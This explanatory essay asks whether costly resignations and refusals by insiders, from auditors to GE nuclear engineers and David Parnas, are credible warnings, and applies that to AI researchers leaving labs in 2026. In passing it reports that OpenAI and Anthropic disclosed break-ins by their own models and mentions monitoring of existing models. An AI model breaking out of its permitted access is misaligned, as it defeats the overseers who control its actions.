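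Share prices reflect investors' fears rather than what later happens to a company, so none of these price studies can show how often an auditor's resignation was a false alarm. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* looks at later events. Companies that parted abruptly from their auditors were more likely to lose their stock-market listing in the following year than companies that planned the change. The abrupt partings were also more often due to the auditor resigning.

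Beneish and colleagues also report that when an auditor dropped one client without explanation, share prices rose at the auditor's other poorly performing clients in the same industry. Investors seem to have reasoned that the auditor had reviewed all its risky clients and that the ones it kept had passed. The auditor's decision to stay was reassuring because it could easily have left; an accounting firm with hundreds of clients can readily drop one more, while it is harder for a researcher to leave their only employer.

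### Employees who buy shares

Most AI researchers are ordinary employees, not directors or auditors who see the accounts. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, tested whether ordinary employees know anything that investors don't. Many American companies let staff buy company shares out of their pay, usually at a discount. Over the next year, shares did better at companies where employees below the executive level had bought heavily than at companies where they had bought little.

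The private information is probably mundane, such as whether orders are coming in, whether the new product works, and whether good colleagues are leaving. No single employee needs to know much, because thousands of small purchases are combined, and the errors of optimists and pessimists partly cancel out.

Good morale could also explain the result. Contented employees may both buy more shares and work harder, so the company does well without anyone having foreseen it. The discount, which can be as much as 15%, also makes buying worthwhile for employees with no opinion about the company. And staff can be wrong as a group. The economist Shlomo Benartzi found in 2001 that employees put about 40% of their optional retirement contributions into company shares at companies whose shares had done best over the previous ten years, and about 10% at those whose shares had done worst. These choices didn't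 predict how the shares did afterwards.

A false-alarm rate is hard to calculate from purchase data, because buying fewer shares isn't a yes-or-no warning. Returns vary so much between companies that many whose employees bought few shares must still have had a good year. Still, Babenko and Sen's result makes it harder to dismiss what AI researchers know because they aren't executives. But the result is about what large numbers of employees quietly do with their money, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from one employee's choice.

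### Three engineers at General Electric

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose. They were managers who had spent most of their careers at the company, and they gave up their salaries and any realistic chance of another job with a reactor manufacturer. Sixteen days later they told a committee of Congress that the combined defects of nuclear plants made an accident certain, and that "the only question is when, and where".

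They named particular faults, unlike most people who have resigned from AI companies. The best known concerned the Mark I containment, the structure that is supposed to hold in radioactive steam if a reactor's cooling pipes break. The steam is forced down into a ring-shaped pool of water, which condenses it. While testing a newer model, General Electric found that the incoming air and steam would throw the water about and strain the structure in ways the Mark I's designers had never calculated. Bridenbaugh, who had been managing the company's review of the problem, thought some plants should shut until the calculations were done. The three also pointed to damaging vibration inside reactor cores and to the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which began when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set light to the insulation around some cables.

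General Electric and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both replied that they already knew about these problems, were working on them, and saw no reason to close the plants in the meantime. This was meant to reassure people, but it also confirmed that the defects were real. How dangerous they were remained in dispute, and the engineers' sacrifice didn't help settle that, because it was evidence only of their sincerity.

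There were reasons to doubt how much the decision to resign depended on the evidence. The three had ties to Creative Initiative, a Californian spiritual movement whose members were campaigning for a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power, and they resigned four months before the vote. Minor's resignation letter objected to nuclear weapons as well as reactors. They also recovered part of what they had given up by setting up a consultancy that advised states and campaigners on nuclear plants. An outsider who knew this should have treated the resignations as weaker evidence, but had no reason to think differently about the containment, because engineers could check the claim about it for themselves.

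They did check it, and the three were right on that point. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission specified the forces a Mark I containment had to withstand, and the plants' owners spent much of the next decade strengthening the containments.

Their larger prediction is harder to judge. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, and concluded that an accident like it had been "eventually inevitable". That sounds much like what the three engineers had warned. But another company had built the reactor, the reactor didn't have a Mark I containment, and very little radiation escaped.

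In 2011 three reactors with Mark I containments melted down at Fukushima after a tsunami cut off their power and cooling. Bridenbaugh told ABC News that he believed the fault he had resigned over had been fixed there, although he still thought the Mark I somewhat more likely than other designs to release radiation in a serious accident. News reports nonetheless presented the meltdowns as the disaster he had foreseen 35 years earlier.

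Anyone who predicts an accident without giving a date can always say it is still to come. If the three had said that a Mark I containment would fail from these forces within 20 years, they would have been wrong, perhaps because the owners strengthened the containments. Others confirmed one specific claim the three made, and one general forecast came partly true, though for different reasons. The exact disaster they feared has not happened.

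### An argument that anyone could check

David Parnas, a leading authority on software design, gave up far less. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the American government on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The work paid $1,000 a day. He resigned that June, enclosing eight short essays with his letter that explained why nobody would be able to trust the software. *American Scientist* printed the essays that autumn, and they became part of a wider dispute in which thousands of academics pledged to refuse missile-defence money.

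Parnas had worked for the military for years and had no objection to such work, so he was unlikely to be an unconditional objector. But readers didn't need to settle that, because they could examine his argument themselves.

Large programs always contain errors when people first use them. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly hold 15, but a program can work in a million situations and fail in the next. Programmers make software reliable by using it, seeing it fail and fixing it. They couldn't do this with the missile-defence software, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a rehearsal. Its designers wouldn't know what decoys the enemy would use, and the battle would be over within an hour or two, too quickly to fix anything. So nobody could have good reason to rely on the software in its first battle, which would probably be its only one.

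None of these steps depends on secret information, so a reader who thought Parnas was vain or wanted attention would still have had to find a faulty step to reject his argument. In likelihood-ratio terms, his essays were substantial evidence, and his giving up the fees added very little.

Other experts did check Parnas's argument for errors. The panel he had left reported that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into parts that could fight more or less independently, so that an error in one wouldn't bring down the rest. Parnas replied that the parts would still have to work together, and that testing them separately wouldn't be enough to predict how the whole would behave. Frederick Brooks, as eminent in the field as Parnas, told the Senate that he saw no reason why such software couldn't be built. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on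 science, took a view closer to Parnas's, warning of a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war.

The government never built the system, so nobody found out whether Parnas was right. Because he published his reasons, people could argue about the software rather than about him, but the experts still disagreed. A voter who couldn't follow the essays still had to choose between Parnas and Brooks, and knowing that Parnas had given up $1,000 a day wouldn't have helped much.

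### What carries over to AI

The director study could detect a small effect because it covered 14,428 company-years, nearly one in five of which included a bad event. With only 100 surprise departures, one would expect about 22 bad years instead of 19, and luck alone commonly moves such a number by about 4 in either direction. AI companies have had perhaps ten well-known refusals and no catastrophes. Even if AI catastrophes were as common as bad years on the stock market, ten cases would be far too few to tell whether refusals predict them.

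Applying the ratio of 1.2 to Coxon would therefore be a mistake. He gave a reason, gave up money and left in public, while most of the directors did none of these things, so his resignation might deserve a higher ratio. But the directors were reacting to trouble that was often already in their companies' accounts. Coxon was mostly forecasting what future systems will do, which people tend to be worse at, and that might lower the ratio. No data exist that could show which difference matters more.

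Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because serious accidents are rare there too. But reactors have melted down several times, and engineers can also estimate the risk from how often each pump and valve fails and what happens when it does. Nobody has an agreed list of the parts that would have to fail for AI to escape human control, or of how often they would fail.

Giving more weight to departures that come with an explanation carries over better to AI. Investors in the American auditor study reacted only when they learned of a disagreement, and the General Electric engineers were credible mostly because other engineers could confirm a defect. But an AI researcher who is repeatedly right about things outsiders can check could still be wrong about extinction, just as the engineers could be right about the containment but wrong that an accident was certain.

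Refusals could still be useful evidence even after a long run of false alarms. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in a given period is 1%, and a refusal is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming. Outsiders who hear of a refusal should then raise their estimate to about 4%. They would be right to do so even though no catastrophe would follow about 96 times out of 100.

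## Do audiences believe people who pay for their warnings?

The outsider in these examples calculates unusually well. She knows roughly what a researcher gives up by refusing, works out who would have accepted that loss, and goes no higher than a probability of 50% if the evidence supports no more. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how ordinary people treat speakers who give something up or argue against their own interest. People quickly notice a speaker's interests but are worse at judging what a sacrifice is worth.

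### Arguing against yourself

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people an argument for either more or less power for prosecutors and courts, and told them it came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, which was against his own interest.

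Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasoning behind this in 1978. Their participants read a speech in which a politician sided with environmentalists against a company. The speech changed more minds when participants had first learned that he or his audience had ties to business. Those ties gave him no reason to side with environmentalists, so the facts seemed the most likely explanation for what he said. The participants reasoned this way without any algebra, and outsiders should reason the same way about the loyal adviser in the earlier example.

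A speaker's apparent motives matter too. *Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who advocate policies, compared people's guesses about a scientist's motives with how credible they found the scientist. *Controversy matters* covered flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change, and on every topic people who suspected a wish for personal gain found the scientist less credible. But on the first three topics, a belief that the scientist wanted to serve the public had a link with credibility three to five times as strong. So a researcher who gives up her shares removes one suspicion, but she still has to convince people that she is acting for their sake. (The link could also run the other way, if people decide that they dislike a scientist and then assume the worst.)

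Outsiders can learn only from a refusal they hear about, but publicity also makes people suspicious. *Virtue Discounting* reports evidence that people may give a good deed less credit when others can see it, because the person may be doing it for reputation. A researcher who left quietly might look nobler to the few who knew why, but nobody else would learn anything from her refusal.

### Does the size of the sacrifice matter?

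None of those speakers had to give anything up. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) tested sacrifice directly with three controlled experiments in which one player, the sender, threatened another, the receiver. He randomly chose which senders had a strong reason to carry out the threat, and let senders accept a loss they could never recover. In theory, receivers should back down more often when the sender accepts the loss.

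The senders behaved much as the theory predicts, since those with a strong reason to fight were more likely to accept the loss. The receivers did not, and were about equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had given anything up. Quek calls this difference a sender-receiver gap. Threats made without a sacrifice worked on 51% of receivers in an online experiment and 56% in a laboratory one. A researcher who resigns expecting her sacrifice to convince people may be making the same mistake as these senders.

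The losses in those games were small and may not have impressed the receivers. Quek's later survey experiments on the four kinds of cost varied the size of the cost. Each participant read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that sending the threat involved a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6.

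| Kind of cost | No cost | Small cost | Large cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk (lost whatever happens) | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands (due only if the country backs down) | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalments (due over time) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Recoverable (returned if the country keeps its word) | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The rows can't be compared with each other, because even the threats with no cost scored differently depending on how Quek described them. Within the first row, a large sunk cost made the threat clearly more believable. A small one may have made it less believable, although the drop from 3.42 to 2.99 could be due to chance. Participants knew that the scale went up to 10, and Quek suggests that a half-hearted sacrifice can look like a lack of resolve.

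People responded only weakly to costs paid in instalments, and the difference between no cost and a large cost in the instalments row could be chance. People therefore seem to give less weight to later losses. A researcher who takes a long-term pay cut may get less credit than one who loses a large block of shares at once.

These results fit poorly with the model of the 100 researchers. In that model, outsiders learn nothing more from a larger sacrifice within the informative range, but real audiences seem to respond to the size itself. They may be more impressed by a multimillionaire who gives up a sum they barely miss than by a junior researcher who gives up a tenth as much but badly needed it. However, Quek's participants were judging whether a country would keep its word, and a survey about AI researchers might turn out differently.

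### Practising what you preach

Someone who tells you a wild mushroom is safe gives you much better evidence by eating it, because a person who thought it was poisonous would have a strong reason not to. Anthropologists and psychologists call such acts credibility-enhancing displays.

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, tested the idea in a programme that promoted solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteers organised the campaign in each town, and those who had installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't.

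Keen organisers might be both more likely to install solar panels and better at persuading others to do so. To account for this, the researchers used how much sun each organiser's roof gets, which affects whether he can install panels but shouldn't affect how persuasive he is. The advantage of installing remained in this analysis.

In three further experiments, Kraft-Todd and colleagues randomly varied what participants heard about an organiser. (The figures here come from a near-final draft and may differ slightly from the published ones.) In the first, 200 people rated how likely they would be to install panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the organiser had installed them and 3.97 if he hadn't.

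In the second experiment, 399 people read that they had accidentally overheard the organiser saying in confidence what he really thought of solar power. Once they knew his opinion, it hardly mattered whether he had installed panels himself. An organiser who had no panels but privately believed in them scored 4.89, while one who had installed panels but privately thought them no good scored 2.46. People apparently care about the act because they infer the speaker's beliefs from it, and they need it much less if they can learn those beliefs another way.

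This may explain how some journalists came to believe the AI researchers. The day after Coxon resigned, Axios wrote that its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and that they had sounded increasingly spooked. Axios thought it would be reckless not to take these people seriously, because they could see unreleased models. The reporters had in effect overheard the organiser, but most of their readers hadn't, so the readers needed a visible sacrifice more than the reporters did.

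Solar organisers, however, ask people to copy them, whereas Coxon wants voters to support a policy. Climate researchers are a closer comparison. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), in *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility*, studied whether people trust a researcher less if he uses a lot of energy himself. They ran two large online surveys, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, also measured support for policies. In that study, 3,646 people read about a talk by a leading climate researcher with more than 150 publications. He advises his audience to use less energy and recommends one policy, such as a carbon tax. Then somebody asks about his own house. In one version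 it is modest with a low energy bill, and in the other it is large with a high one.

Participants rated the researcher's credibility at 0.51 when his bill was low and 0.07 when it was high, on a scale from −1 to +1. In the 2016 work, the scores were 0.55 and 0.00. Participants were also less willing to support his policy when his bill was high, although his publications were the same in both versions.

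The fall in trust may be smaller than it looks. One of the six statements in the trust score was that the researcher's behaviour matched his advice, which is plainly untrue of the researcher with the big house. If everybody had switched from full agreement to full disagreement on that statement alone, the score would have dropped by 0.33, or three quarters of the difference. Every participant was also told about the researcher's house, so the experiment can't show whether thrift raises trust or extravagance lowers it.

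In a second study, Attari and colleagues found that a researcher who had since cut his energy use recovered most of his lost credibility. By the same logic, if Coxon gave away his OpenAI shares, he could hope to win back many of the people who mocked him for keeping them. But they would learn nothing about AI from his doing so, just as they learn nothing about the atmosphere from a researcher's energy use.

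### Why did Coxon's post spread so far?

Coxon announced his resignation in a post on Tuesday 8 September 2026. The next day he told Mills that he had left before his Anthropic shares vested. The post had more than 115 million views by the time her article appeared. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had roughly 1 million in its first two days.

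The size of Coxon's sacrifice probably doesn't explain why he got more attention. Most of those 115 million views came before the public could read about the shares. Until then, readers could see that he had given up his job, but Leike and Sharma had given up theirs too. Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of his family's wealth, doesn't appear in Lichtenberg's account of notable departures. Rank doesn't explain the difference either, since Leike and Sharma had both led teams and Coxon was one of hundreds of researchers.

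Several other things had changed by September. Huamani reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models about a week apart over the summer. Readers who might once have taken a warning about uncontrollable AI for science fiction now had a recent example of it.

Many Americans had also turned against the data centres that AI runs on. Lichtenberg writes that organised opposition barely existed when Leike resigned. Three polling and research groups found that opposition became the majority view in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Public hostility can't be the full explanation, because Sharma's post drew fewer views than Leike's even though the public was more hostile by then. But Sharma's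 letter was also much vaguer.

Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon's account. This probably helped, but Hubinger's endorsement came the day after the post, which was already spreading fast by then. The colleagues may have spoken up partly because so many people were reading it.

Three posts are too few to tell apart explanations that all predict the same pattern. But the visible sacrifice is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference in views, since it was much the same each time while views varied more than a hundredfold. Luck may also have mattered.

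### How a crowd can agree while knowing little

Economists use the term "information cascade" for a model of how luck can decide what a crowd believes. For example, people might decide one after another whether to take a warning seriously. Each starts out undecided, with a little evidence of her own that is right 60% of the time. She can see what everyone before her decided, but not why.

If the first two people take the warning seriously, the third should too, even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Others then can't infer her evidence from her decision, so the fourth person is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. Eventually a pair agrees, and everyone after them follows.

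The crowd in a cascade ends up wrong 31% of the time, not much better than the 40% for a person deciding alone. If 1,000 people had written down their own views before looking at anyone else's, the majority would almost certainly have been right. Each person in the cascade makes the best use of what she can see, but together they leave nearly all of their evidence unused.

Someone with much better evidence can break the pattern. A person whose evidence is right 80% of the time should trust it over the first two people's evidence, so an informed insider who disagreed with the crowd would have good reason to say so.

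In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Lichtenberg takes the idea from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. As Lichtenberg points out, a true warning can spread this way as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience is no evidence that he was right or wrong.

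Suppose the legislator from the earlier examples reads about Coxon's refusal in the newspaper and raises her estimate from 20% to 50%. A colleague and then a constituent also mention it to her. If she treats each mention as a new refusal, she goes to 80% and then to 94%. She should stay at 50%, because all three sources are describing the same refusal.

### What people believed afterwards

View counts don't measure agreement. X can count the same person more than once, and people who share a post to mock it also add to its views. Lichtenberg treats the hundred million views as a sign that the public had become willing to take talk of extinction seriously, but we would have to ask people what they thought to know that.

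That autumn, The National reported on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. This shows widespread unease, but one poll can't show whether opinion changed in September. People worried about their jobs or electricity bills might have given the same answer in August.

Polls on data centres are weak evidence of whether Coxon's post persuaded people. Before the post, Gallup and Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% of people opposed a data centre in their area. Afterwards, The National cited a Quinnipiac poll in which about 73% of voters opposed building them in their communities. The figures are similar, but the pollsters asked different questions, and people can oppose a data centre because of its noise rather than because they fear extinction.

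None of these polls isolates the effect of a resignation. Even if one pollster had asked the same question in August and October, people would have heard plenty of other AI news in between. A survey experiment could do better by giving the same warning to three randomly chosen groups, telling one that the researcher still worked at the company, another that he had resigned, and the third that he had also given up his shares. It would need about 1,450 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. It would also help to ask respondents separately whether they thought he was sincere and how dangerous they thought AI was, because a sacrifice could convince many more people of his sincerity but hardly change their view of the danger.

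### How politicians reacted

Politicians from both parties responded to Coxon faster than they had to earlier departures. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had been working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

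Sanders already wanted to slow the AI industry down, so his support shows little about what the resignation changed. Cruz's reaction is the most surprising, because he had argued for light regulation. But a senator loses very little by calling something scary, so a vote for a bill that AI companies oppose would be much better evidence that Cruz had changed his mind.

President Trump, by contrast, called anxieties about AI a "hoax", The National reports, and opposed regulation because he thought it would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. He was responding to the general backlash, not judging Coxon in particular. In September he also hosted technology executives at the White House, where they signed an agreement, billed as morally binding, that encourages companies to adopt internal controls and bring in an outside auditor. Though he dismissed the public's fears, he evidently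 still wanted companies to be seen doing something about them.

Officials who restricted the industry had mostly started before Coxon resigned, and over a different complaint. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict data centres, which both had previously welcomed. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year.

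The political scientist LaGina Gause suggests why politicians might respond more readily to such local campaigns. In *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022), she argues that legislators learn from a protest how much participants care about an issue, and learn more when protesting is hard for those participants. Losing a day's pay, for example, is a nuisance to a lawyer but may leave a cleaner unable to pay her rent. Gause finds that American legislators respond more to protesters than to people who don't protest, and that the difference is larger for low-income, racial minority and ethnic minority protesters than for white and affluent ones. Online protest, which demands little of anyone, is less effective than protest in person.

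AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, so on Gause's account legislators would give their protests less weight than those of poorer people. There are also too few researchers to swing an election. A senator who changes his position because 100 million people looked at a post may be responding to what he thinks voters care about, without having learned anything new about the danger. Gause's legislators have good reason to respond to voters' concerns, which are part of their job, but their response isn't evidence of whether the researchers are right.

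### When a refusal only makes people look

A sacrifice may be useful even if audiences don't interpret it correctly. Rasmusen (1993), in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*, considered political acts whose only message is "I want to change your mind very much!" Such an act contains no arguments or facts, but it can lead a politician to study an issue she would otherwise have ignored.

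Rasmusen's model has a lobbyist who knows what voters want and a politician who doesn't. He notes that it also applies to protests, and it can be adapted to a researcher who refuses to work in order to get a slowdown. Suppose a legislator again starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. A wrong decision, in either direction, would be as bad for her as losing $100,000. An inquiry would settle the question but cost her $30,000 in time and staff. If she does nothing, she expects to lose only $20,000, so she doesn't investigate, and in 1,000 such cases she would miss 200 real dangers.

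Now add a researcher who knows the truth but wants a slowdown either way, and values it at four times what refusing costs him. If she believed every refusal, he would always refuse. If she checked every refusal, he would never bluff, and then she would have no reason to check. They settle somewhere in between:

- He refuses whenever the risk is high, and bluffs in about 11% of the cases where it is low.
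- A refusal therefore means a 70% chance that the risk is high. Trusting him without checking would cost her $30,000 on average, exactly as much as the inquiry.
- She checks three refusals in four. A bluff then succeeds one time in four, which is just too seldom for him to gain by it.

Her mistakes fall from 200 in 1,000 cases to about 21, all of them unnecessary slowdowns. The loss from refusing doesn't separate honest researchers from bluffers here, because it is the same for both. Researchers stay mostly honest because she might check.

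Refusals can also do harm. If an inquiry cost only $10,000 and nobody could refuse, the legislator would investigate without prompting and make no mistakes. When refusals are possible, she investigates only after somebody refuses, and she accepts a quarter of the refusals unchecked. She saves money but makes about 6 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Rasmusen concludes that protests are most useful on issues that politicians wrongly consider settled or find difficult to investigate, and harmful where politicians would have investigated anyway.

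Such acts work only if the politician is already in the habit of looking into them. In another outcome of the model, she ignores them because she isn't used to them, so nobody performs them and she never learns that they could be useful. A researcher who would resign only to get attention has little reason to do so in a country where resignations never lead to an inquiry.

An inquiry could answer some of the questions that AI researchers raise. For example, someone with access to OpenAI's logs could find out how many of the incidents alleged in California's lawsuit were serious. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators access in October, a month after Coxon left, although the summer's break-ins had already given it a reason to do so.

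But the legislator in the example can settle the matter with a $30,000 inquiry, and no inquiry can settle Coxon's main claim, which is about systems that don't exist yet. If an inquiry cost the legislator more than $50,000, half of what a mistake would cost, checking a refusal would no longer be worthwhile and the arrangement would stop working. She could still investigate smaller questions, such as whether a company's monitoring works on the models it already has.
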